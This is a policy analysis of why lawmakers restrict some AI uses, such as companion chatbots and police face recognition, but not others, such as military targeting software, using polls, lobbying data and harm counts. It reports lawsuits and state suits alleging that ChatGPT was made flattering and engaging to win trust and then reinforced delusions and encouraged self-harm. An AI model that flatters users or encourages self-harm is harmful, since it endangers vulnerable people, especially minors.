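Public surveillance gets the EU's strictest score of the eight uses in the German survey because the AI Act bans most live face recognition by police. Public fear does not obviously explain this. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, a UK government study, cites a 2025 survey in which 91% of people in Britain thought that face recognition was beneficial for policing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* reports that 39% were concerned about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that more local officials opposed than supported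 a ban on police use, although majorities wanted stricter requirements for AI in court decisions and bias audits for AI in employment.

Britain and the United States are outside the EU, and people might object more to live scanning of crowds than to face recognition in general. The German results also depend heavily on wording. Germans rated the risk of AI that supervises public behaviour at 45.8 and the risk of AI that prevents crimes at 15.3, though a police force might describe the same cameras either way.

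National averages also don't show which groups are afraid. In the British survey, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about police face recognition. Unfairness is one of the traits in the dread factor. A law that protects the people most likely to suffer from false matches could reflect their fears rather than the majority's.

The British survey also asked which uses people had heard of. Of the 3,513 participants, 93% knew of driverless cars and 90% of police face recognition, but only 18% knew of AI's use in welfare benefits (Say, 2025, *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*). Yet benefit systems caused the largest known scandals over automated decisions, in Michigan and the Netherlands. People are unlikely to demand rules for a use they haven't heard of. The AI Act nevertheless classifies software that decides eligibility for public benefits as high-risk,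 so public alarm can't be the only reason a use gets regulated.

### Chatbots and children

American polls show very strong support for keeping some chatbots away from children. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, polled more than 2,000 registered voters in February 2026. Of all respondents, 82% wanted to bar under-16s from chatbots designed for romantic or erotic relationships, and 68% strongly agreed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want AI Safeguards by a 9 to 1 Margin* reports that 93% of Kamala Harris's voters and 96% of Donald Trump's opposed sexualised chatbots for minors. In the National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026), eight in ten parents of schoolchildren wanted Congress to pass meaningful protections for children.

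All three organisations campaign on the subject or have a clear interest in it, and few people would tell a pollster that they favour sexualised chatbots for children. But the majorities are so large and so similar across parties that loaded wording is unlikely to explain all of them.

The polls support only part of what legislators have done. New York also bans flattery, personal opinions and references to old health information when a chatbot talks to a minor. A voter who opposes erotic chatbots for 14-year-olds may not object to a chatbot that praises their homework. According to the Institute for Family Studies, 90% of Americans think families should be able to sue an AI company whose product contributed to harms such as suicide or addiction in their child, but only the attorney general can enforce the final version of New York's new law.

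AI companions have some of the traits that make a hazard seem unknown. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) notes that 72% of American teenagers have used them, often without their parents' knowledge. Adults may not be very familiar with them either, though estimates of use vary widely. Imagining the Digital Future's *AI Companion Poll* (2026) found that 36% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used companions, compared with 14% of those over 65. But The Next Web (2026) reports that only 4% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for companionship. The pollsters presumably defined companionship differently.

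Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 9,750 American adults in May and June, nearly six in ten supported a ban on social media for under-16s, even though most Americans have known social media for well over a decade. Support for a romantic chatbot ban is higher, but the questions are too different to attribute the gap to novelty, since social media has many uses unrelated to sex or romance.

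### Where dread explains the rules

The dread explanation works best within military AI. People accept autonomous killing least, and it is the use that diplomats debate in Geneva and the Pentagon sends for senior review. Targeting decision support meets less public resistance and gets fewer special rules, even though it could kill as many people. But dread explains only which weapons receive attention. It has not produced a binding treaty, and the AI Act excludes both autonomous weapons and military software that analyses satellite images.

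The EU's treatment of courts also matches public fear, since people in many countries fear AI judges and the EU classes court software as high-risk. Its treatment of hiring matches less closely, because it was willing to postpone the rules even though hiring was one of the most feared uses in the German survey.

Cars and medical devices are poor evidence that public dread drives regulation. In Europe they have the same score as AI in courts, though Germans rated self-driving cars little more than half as risky as AI in courts. Their strict rules mostly come from product laws older than public worry about AI. Police face recognition is the clearest case of a strict rule without matching public alarm, at least where pollsters have asked about it directly.

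The rules for children's AI companions partly match public fear. Children are vulnerable, their parents often can't see the conversations, and voters of both parties want limits on sexual and romantic chatbots. But if dread of the technology were the main cause, the rules for adults should be stricter too. In the February poll, 61% of voters said it was unacceptable for companies to offer romantic or erotic chatbots at all, yet New York lets companies offer them to any adult who passes an age check.

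## What else decides which AI uses lawmakers restrict?

Legal authority, military rivalry, organised interests, visible victims and news coverage also help explain which AI uses lawmakers restrict, though none of them accounts for every case. Public fear does not explain why the EU exempted warfare, which Germans rated as riskier than almost any other use of AI, or why New York's new protections end when a user turns 18.

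### Who has the power to make the rule

Legislators can restrict only what they have authority over. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a chapter on targeting software in the AI Act would have invited a legal challenge, no matter how dangerous members of the European Parliament thought it was.

But the exemption also partly reflects what governments wanted, because they made it wider than the treaties clearly required. In 2020 the EU's top court ruled that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves, and that EU law still applies when a state imposes duties on private companies. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), member states tried in 2021 to extend the exception to companies in a planned privacy regulation. They later put almost the same wording into the AI Act. The court could still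 narrow the exemption.

American states have no authority over how the Pentagon picks targets, but they have strong consumer protection laws and officials who enforce them. Existing powers like these also let governments act quickly. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to block ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. EU negotiators had been working on the AI Act since 2021 and didn't agree on its text until December 2023.

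The voting rule is the obstacle at the Geneva weapons talks. The talks run by consensus, so a proposal has to satisfy the least willing delegate rather than the one in the middle, as it would under majority voting. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed a binding protocol early in the November conference. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. If so, the majority's concessions on wording had little chance of securing consensus.

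Legal authority does not explain the US Congress's choices. The constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces and regulate interstate commerce, so it could restrict both targeting software and chatbots. Yet on autonomous weapons it has mainly asked the Pentagon for reports on changes to its directive on them and on the weapons it approves and deploys, while it has done a lot of work on protecting children online. The House passed a package of children's bills in June 2026. In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version, which would also make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*).

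The consensus rule also doesn't explain why the governments that want a treaty haven't written one among themselves, though they may doubt it would be worth much unless the strongest military powers joined.

### Fear of losing to a rival

Suppose two hostile states are each deciding whether to limit their autonomous weapons. The table gives invented payoffs from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with state A's payoff first.

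| | B limits its weapons | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits its weapons** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B limits its weapons, A gets 4 by refusing to do the same and 3 by joining in. If B refuses, A gets 2 by refusing too and 1 by limiting its weapons alone. A therefore does better without limits whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both refuse and get 2, although each would prefer the 3 they could have had under a treaty.

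Real states deal with each other for decades, which gives them a reason to keep their promises. If the payoffs are points per year, A scores 3 in each year that both sides keep a treaty. If A secretly breaks it, A scores 4 a year until B notices and 2 a year afterwards, when neither side limits its weapons. If A's leaders look ahead ten years, they gain from cheating only if they can hide it for more than five.

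Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. Governments could count missile silos by satellite during the Cold War, but satellite images can't show whether a drone needs a person's approval before it fires. An army might be able to remove that step with a software update. Two governments that preferred mutual limits could still refuse to sign because neither could check whether the other was complying.

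American officials talk as though they were in such a race. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and concludes that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation. ASIS's *Trump Signs AI EO* quotes Trump's warning that "China will easily catch us" without a single federal standard. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, since a government that disliked regulation for other reasons would probably mention China too.

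The payoffs in the table may also be wrong. If leaders value mutual limits at 4 and a one-sided advantage at only 3, each side does best by limiting its weapons as long as it expects the other to do so. Rivals have sometimes agreed to such limits, as when they banned blinding lasers in 1995 and when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither agreement required much sacrifice, because armies had other ways to disable soldiers and neither president is likely to have wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Autonomous drones are already useful, so armies would lose more by giving them up.

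Rivalry between the United States and China can't explain why governments restrict companion chatbots. Washington wants the companies that make the most capable American chatbots to beat China. If fear of falling behind decided every rule, both countries would leave their chatbot companies alone, but China's rules on companions are stricter than those of most American states. Perhaps lawmakers see little risk that banning romantic chatbots for teenagers would make their country lose a war.

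### Who pays for a rule and who gains from it

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides bargain | Entrepreneurial politics: the policy usually fails unless someone rouses the public |
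| **Many people pay** | Client politics: the beneficiaries tend to get their way quietly | Majoritarian politics: the policy passes if most people think it worthwhile |

The argument is that people get involved in politics when they each have enough at stake. Suppose a rule would cost one company $50 million and save five million families $20 each. The families would gain $100 million in total, twice what the company would lose. But the company would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any parent would take a day off work to testify for $20.

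Strict rules for hiring software, targeting software and AI companions all fall mainly into Wilson's entrepreneurial category, because each would impose costs on identifiable companies and benefit a much larger group. Wilson's categories alone therefore don't distinguish the three. They differ in how strong the opponents of the rules are and whether anyone organises the people who would benefit.

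Defence suppliers are in the best position to avoid restrictions. American defence companies report well over $100 million a year in federal lobbying, though most of it concerns budgets and contracts rather than AI. They may not need to lobby much against limits on targeting, because their main customer opposes such limits too. The limits would mostly benefit foreign civilians, whom Wilson's scheme doesn't really cover because they can't vote for the legislators concerned. The exemption for military AI looks more like client politics, because a small group of suppliers and ministries gains while a scattered population abroad bears the risk.

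Employers are numerous but well organised. The US Chamber of Commerce reports spending roughly $70 million a year on lobbying on all subjects, and it was still asking Colorado for a longer grace period after the state weakened its law. Job applicants seldom learn that software rejected them, so few campaign. Privacy and civil rights groups act on their behalf but have much less money.

Specialist companion companies are weaker. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of its former value. A firm in that condition can't do much to stop a bill. The bankruptcy shows how fragile the business was, but it came after most of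 the new laws, so it doesn't show that legislators picked an easy target.

The new companion laws also reach much richer companies. In 2024, Meta reported about $24 million in federal lobbying and OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 in 2023. Leading the Future, a political fund, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules over state ones. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman best known for a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. Bores also sponsored the Assembly version of the state's companion bill, which became law anyway.

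The industry suffered an even clearer defeat in July 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Google and OpenAI had supported the idea of Congress taking AI regulation away from the states. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025). Money alone can't explain that vote or the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the Pentagon refused limits that its supplier had asked for.

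### How one death led to a statute

Wilson thought that entrepreneurial politics needed someone to turn a widespread but weak interest into a cause, often after a scandal. Bereaved parents have done much to turn concern about AI companions into a cause. The dates below follow the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
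| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| August 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI in San Francisco |
| September 2025 | His father, Matthew, testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| October 2025 | Senators Hawley, who chaired the hearing, and Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act |
| September 2026 | California's governor signs Adam's Law |
| July 2027 | The law's main duties are due to start |

The statute came only about a year after the lawsuit. The lawsuit made the chat logs public, and at the hearing Matthew Raine could use his son's conversations to describe how a homework helper had become a "suicide coach". The senators could understand his allegation without a study of average effects.

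Adam's death probably affected how quickly California legislated and what the law said more than whether it legislated at all. A state senator had introduced SB 243, the first companion law, in January 2025, before Adam died. Sewell Setzer's mother had sued Character.AI three months before that, and she also testified at the September hearing. By then, legislators were dealing with a series of similar cases. In February 2026, campaigners in Los Angeles displayed photographs of 50 children on giant smartphones in a memorial to young people who had died because of online harms, pictured in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

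Such stories may be powerful because people respond more strongly to one identified person than to statistics. In 2007, Deborah Small and colleagues gave people a chance to donate part of a $5 payment to a hunger charity. Those who read about one named girl gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. But a 2023 replication with about 1,000 people found no support for the effect, so it may not be reliable.

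The victims' legal position seems a stronger explanation. American parents can sue, obtain a company's records, testify and vote. The families of the 157 people who died at the school in Minab, Iran, can do almost none of this. American law bars damages claims over the military's wartime combat activities, so no court is likely to order the Pentagon or Palantir to hand over records of what the targeting software recommended. The deaths in Minab, many of them children's, were at least as shocking as any chatbot case, but the families lack a way to put evidence before lawmakers.

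#### The attorneys general

State attorneys general have taken up the parents' cause. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. In a demand that has little to do with teenagers, some also want the courts to restrict work on self-improving AI unless developers can show that it is aligned with human values.

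OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users, such as parental controls and break reminders, and that states should make policy for the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Fewer may have joined this time because the cause has become more partisan, or only because other states are waiting to see what happens. Those states have a financial reason to watch, since the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

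Political ambition probably plays a part too. Voters elect the attorney general in all eight states, and protecting children from a technology company is an attractive campaign issue. Levy points out that Governor Hochul was campaigning for re-election when she signed New York's companion law. This makes the lawsuits and the law poor evidence of how officials rank the dangers of different AI uses, though it doesn't make them wrong.

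A visible victim doesn't always lead to a new law. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters because of a false face recognition match. He sued, and in 2021 he testified to Congress. The 2024 settlement barred Detroit police from arresting people based on face recognition alone, but there is still no federal law on the subject. Like the Raine family, Williams was publicly identified, had a lawyer and a documented error, and got a hearing. Unlike the Raines' son, he was an adult and survived, and his complaint was against the police, whom many legislators are reluctant to restrict.

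### News coverage and public alarm

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why some minor accidents cause great alarm while serious hazards, such as radon gas in homes, attract little interest. They compared society to a stereo receiver, with scientists, journalists, campaign groups, public agencies and friends acting as "stations". Each station picks out some of the information it receives, interprets it and passes on a changed version, which can make the risk seem larger or smaller.

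How far information spreads depends on how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. All four help news of deaths linked to chatbots to spread. Newspapers cover the deaths repeatedly, companies and families disagree about the cause, the chat logs are dramatic, and a machine pretending to be a child's friend is an unsettling image.

The alarm can then affect products well beyond the one that caused it. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese in the 1980s, its French competitors were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. Something similar may have happened with chatbots. Some of the earliest cases involved Character.AI, a specialist companion app, but New York's definition also appears to cover general assistants and many homework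 helpers.

Kasperson and colleagues did not think there was one "true" risk that society then distorts, and they described their work as a framework rather than a finished theory. A weakness of the framework is that predicting whether society will amplify or play down a risk is much harder than saying which it did once the hazard has become famous or obscure.

In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein proposed a more specific mechanism called an availability cascade. People tend to think a danger is more likely if they can easily recall an example. Each person who expresses alarm gives others a reason to be alarmed, and those with doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous.

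A state senator might privately think that a ban on chatbots' opinions is badly drafted but vote for it anyway. If several colleagues have spoken for the bill, she may wonder whether they know something she doesn't. She also knows that an election opponent could portray a no vote as indifference to teenagers who died. Her yes vote makes it harder for the next doubter to vote no, so the bill could pass unanimously even if a third of the chamber had reservations.

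The votes would also be unanimous if everybody agreed, and polls suggest that nearly everybody does agree about sexualised chatbots for minors. The cascade explanation is more plausible for the less obvious parts of the laws, such as New York's ban on flattery.

#### Does coverage lead to regulation?

An informal analysis of 2015 to 2025 tried to measure the link between news and regulation using a large database of news articles, Google search data and a hand-made list of regulatory events. AI-related events on the list rose from about one every seven months to one a month after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

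The details fit poorly with a media panic. Coverage of AI was at its most positive during the same period. Greater search interest predicted more positive coverage later, but not the reverse, which suggests that journalists were following the public. Once the analysis controlled for searches, the amount of coverage did not help predict regulatory events.

Even the evidence linking public attention to regulation was inconclusive. ChatGPT's release raised searches, news coverage and political interest at about the same time, so this single jump can't show which caused the others. The data also cover AI as a whole, so they can't explain why legislators turned to chatbots and not to targeting software.

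Some critics also complain that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

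The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people thought more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign that the headlines distracted them from those harms. But after correction for the number of tests, that result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

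This is good evidence about how readers react to a few headlines on one occasion, but weaker evidence about legislatures, which have limited time. People can worry about two things at once, but a committee can't spend the same hour on two bills. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee and is helping to write a bill on catastrophic AI risks, cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. In this case, concern about a present harm displaced work on catastrophic risks, the reverse of what critics fear.

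The Minab strike is the hardest case for explanations based on news coverage. The story had a high death toll, dramatic pictures, disputed facts and a famous AI product, and it was reported worldwide. Almost nine months later, governments in Geneva still would not agree to negotiate on autonomous weapons, and their talks did not cover targeting support.

### Child safety in the fight over state AI laws

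The American dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws helps test these explanations. Congress has authority over all such laws, the argument about China applies to all of them, and the same companies lobby against many of them. Yet politicians have repeatedly given child safety special treatment.

| Date | Proposal | Treatment of state child safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation | No special exemption for AI-specific laws |
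| June 2025 | Five-year compromise | Exempt if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Any bill the administration drafts must not override them |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Exempt if "generally applicable" |
| June 2026 | White House offer to senators | Three-year override in exchange for federal child safety laws |
| September 2026 | Senate draft on catastrophic risks | Override of state AI laws, but no published text |

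The compromise of June 2025 lasted about a day. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated it with Cruz but then withdrew, saying the wording was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that parents of children who had died because of online harms were among those asking senators to remove the ban. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators, and Conservatives*, from Senator Blackburn's office, reports that 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the ban. Cruz said "outside interests" were to blame for the deal's collapse. Concern for children can't be the only reason for the 99 to 1 vote, since governors and attorneys general were also defending their own powers.

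The December order requires any bill the administration proposes to spare child safety laws, but it criticises Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name. Both kinds of law regulate private companies and would add to what the order calls a "patchwork" of state rules. Children who are harmed attract more sympathy than the victims of biased hiring software, who are adults and usually don't know they were harmed. But sympathy isn't the whole explanation, because the order also spares state rules on data centre infrastructure and on a state's own use of AI, which don't have grieving parents campaigning for them.

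The exemption is also narrower than it sounds, because it limits only what the administration may recommend to Congress. The part of the order that sets up the task force to challenge state laws in court has no exception for children.

The administration's proposals became less generous to state laws once it supplied more detail. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins with children and asks Congress to require features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. But it would protect only "generally applicable" state laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A law written specifically for chatbots, like New York's or California's, might not qualify.

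Carson (2026) argues in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* that the framework would prevent states from requiring safety tests before a chatbot's release. He compares this to letting families sue an airline after a crash while banning anyone from testing its planes. He also says that the White House reportedly resisted children's AI bills in Utah and Florida. Carson is a committed opponent who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation and helps lead a political fund to which Anthropic has given $20 million, but his reading of the phrase "generally applicable" is reasonable. The framework does mention "particular laws to protect children" elsewhere, but only as an example of general laws, so courts could disagree about what it allows.

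Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that in June 2026 the administration offered to support two child safety measures, the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification, and a bill against unauthorised digital replicas in return for a three-year block on state AI laws. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the ten-year ban, was leading the drafting. In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

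Children's bills are popular enough to attract votes that the override could not win alone, but combining the two could leave children with fewer protections. If Congress passed both and courts then decided that the companion laws were not generally applicable, federal duties would replace California's risk assessments and New York's list of banned features. The House and Senate disagree on how strong those duties should be, and only the Senate committee's package would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors.

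Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) argues that this could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. New York's companion law is due to take effect on 1 January, before the new Congress meets.

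## Does legislative attention track expected harm?

Nobody can calculate the expected harm of most AI uses, so it is hard to prove that lawmakers are focusing on the wrong ones. Older hazards, such as pesticides and toxic waste, are easier to study because regulators have had decades to collect data on them. If legislators' attention did not track expected harm for those hazards either, a mismatch in AI law may need no explanation specific to AI.

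### Experts, polls and pollution

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare the problems the agency dealt with. They divided its work into 31 problems and ranked them separately for cancer, other harm to health, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. The group published the rankings in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*, and Frederick Allen described the results in *EPA Journal* (1987). The group did not combine the four rankings, so *Unfinished Business* did not name a worst problem overall.

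A rough comparison with opinion polls showed that the agency's priorities and legal powers matched public concern better than they matched the experts' rankings. Allen listed the largest disagreements, and *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #16*, a campaigning newsletter from the Environmental Research Foundation, gives the levels of public concern.

| Problem | Experts' view of the risk | Public concern |
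|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Medium to low | High |
| Accidents at chemical plants | Medium to low | High |
| Pesticides | Relatively high | Medium |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | Relatively high | Medium |
| Indoor air pollution | Relatively high | Low |
| Consumer products | Relatively high | Low |
| Global warming | Relatively high | Low |

Allen thought the main reason was that the public lacked the experts' information, and noted that some findings had surprised even the experts. But better-informed voters might not have changed the agency's priorities much. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, Morgenstern (1987) also blamed political pressure, bureaucratic habits, poor data and detailed instructions in statutes. If Congress has ordered the agency to spend money on cleaning up waste dumps, it can't spend that money on indoor air.

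The study is good evidence of a mismatch, but its rankings were the judgements of 75 officials, not a count of deaths. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reported that the EPA's outside science advisers had also found that the agency's funding matched public opinion more closely than scientific assessments. The advisers reached that view after reviewing the 1987 rankings, so their report was not an independent test.

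### The price of a year of life

Rankings of risk don't show how much harm a rule would remove, or at what cost. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collects estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to limits on benzene.

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
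| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive, controlling chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per year of life saved. Tengs and John Graham, who ran a risk research centre at Harvard, then examined 185 of the measures. They estimated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones. Graham called the country's failure to do so "statistical murder".

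Graham later took charge of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling attacked the research behind his reputation. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), she showed that many of the least cost-effective measures were not real rules. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the EPA had put only 11 of those into effect. Nobody had proposed the $99 billion rule on paper mills. The claimed savings therefore included money that nobody was spending. She also objected that the method counted only lives saved and ignored other benefits, such as preventing nonfatal illness.

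Tengs replied in Senate testimony that the second study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. The experts she and Graham had interviewed said some firms might control a toxic substance without a rule requiring it. That may be true of cheap measures, but Heinzerling is surely right that few firms would voluntarily spend tens of millions of dollars per year of life saved when most of the benefit went to other people.

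Economists had already been arguing about such tables for years. Morrall, of the White House budget office, published a famous one in 1986 that covered 44 federal rules. About half of them cost far more per life saved than workers demand in extra pay for a similar risk. Critics objected to discounting, which makes a death prevented in the future count for less than one prevented today. At 10% a year, a cancer death prevented 30 years from now counts as about 0.06 of a death, so a rule that costs $1 million per death prevented appears to cost more than $17 million.

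The older evidence suggests that attention often follows public concern, but it is much weaker evidence that the final rules are badly chosen. The EPA rejected many of the most expensive measures, often because the costs seemed to outweigh the benefits. Agencies may correct for some of legislators' misplaced attention before rules become binding. State legislatures write many of the detailed duties in AI legislation themselves, so there is often no agency to make that correction.

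### Which AI uses get the bills and the laws

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for its clients, produces the most detailed counts. Its *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports 1,208 AI bills and 144 new laws in 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. Of the 144 laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes.

Other trackers get different results because they define AI legislation differently. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues) counted 159 AI laws in the same year. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports only about 100. Its largest category was government's own use of AI, with 20% of bills, and deepfakes were part of a much smaller one. Deepfakes therefore dominate only if a tracker includes every change to the laws on sexual images and gives deepfakes their own category.

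Chatbots rose sharply on state legislative agendas in 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 at the same point in 2025. AI companions were the most active subject, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws. The count excludes California's Adam's Law and New York's ban on unsafe features, which came later. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the start-up advocacy group Engine, reports that Maine banned therapy chatbots in 2026. A year earlier, the state had only required businesses to disclose when a customer was talking to an AI.

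The share of bills that pass varies a lot by subject. The first three rows below come from MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*, which covers only part of the year. The fourth comes from Brennen's 2026 count and the last from the 2025 report.

| Subject | Bills | Laws | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, 2025 | 301 | 68 | 23% |
| Government use of AI, 2025 | 64 | 13 | 20% |
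| Health care, 2025 | 83 | 9 | 11% |
| AI companions, first half of 2026 | More than 100 | 14 | Under 14% |
| Broad bans on algorithmic discrimination, 2025 | Dozens | 0 | 0% |

A count of bills can therefore give a different impression from a count of laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classified 9.6% of the 2025 bills it tracked as employment bills and 3.8% as chatbot bills. Yet several chatbot bills became law that year, while MultiState's list of new laws that put duties on companies has none on hiring. Legislators had considered hiring software but couldn't agree on what to do about it.

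### Many laws ask nothing of companies

In November 2025, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that only 26 of the 136 AI laws enacted so far that year put duties on private companies that develop or use AI. The rest included laws that set up study groups, allowed tests of self-driving cars, or governed only public bodies. The table compares each subject's share of all 136 laws with its share of the 26.

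| Subject | Share of all 136 laws | Share of the 26 with duties on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 48% | 8% |
| Health care | At least 7% | 35% |
| Chatbots, other than those posing as health workers | At least 4% | 19% |
| Hiring | No count | 0% |

By this measure, health care rather than deepfakes got the most attention. Nine of the 26 laws concern it, including Nebraska's rule that an algorithm can't be the sole basis for refusing to cover treatment.

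A law can be strict without placing requirements on companies. Most deepfake laws target the person who makes or shares the image, who may go to prison. That penalty scores 4 on the stringency scale, though these laws cost the technology industry almost nothing. Adam's Law includes risk assessments, audits and time limits, but it adds only one to the total, the same as a law that sets up a committee.

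### Laws beside incidents and deaths

The next table has large gaps because no published data set gives every use's share of incidents. The incident figures come from the AI Incident Database. Sexual deepfakes made up 12 of the 148 incidents it added between May and July 2026. Of its several hundred entries for 2025, 12 are about chatbots and suicide or self-harm. The death counts are the minimum numbers that investigators, journalists or lawsuits have linked to each use. The last column gives each use's share of the 183 deaths in the table.

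| Use | Share of state AI laws, 2025 | Share of recorded incidents | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 48% | 8%, sexual only | No count |
| Government use, including benefits | 14% | No count | No count |
| Health care | At least 7% | No count | No verified count |
| Chatbots | At least 4% | Roughly 2 to 3%, self-harm only | About 12, alleged in lawsuits (7%) |
| Hiring and credit | No count | No count | None |
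| Driver assistance and driverless cars | No count | No count | At least 14 (8%) |
| Targeting decision support | 0% | No count | 157, all at Minab (86%) |

The 14 road deaths are 13 from fatal Autopilot crashes, counting one per crash, and a pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018.

The percentages of deaths are less exact than they look, because AI was involved in each case but nobody has shown that all 183 people would have lived without it. Including all 1,443 civilians whom monitors verified as killed in the first weeks of the Iran campaign would raise the share for targeting to 98%, but it would also count many deaths that may have had nothing to do with software. Even if only a tenth of the Minab deaths were due to AI, targeting would still account for more deaths than chatbots.

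### Which conclusions survive a change of measure?

Recorded deaths are only one way to rank harm. The next table shows which use comes first under several others.

| Measure | Use with the most recorded harm | Attention to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths anywhere | Targeting decision support | No state laws, little from Congress |
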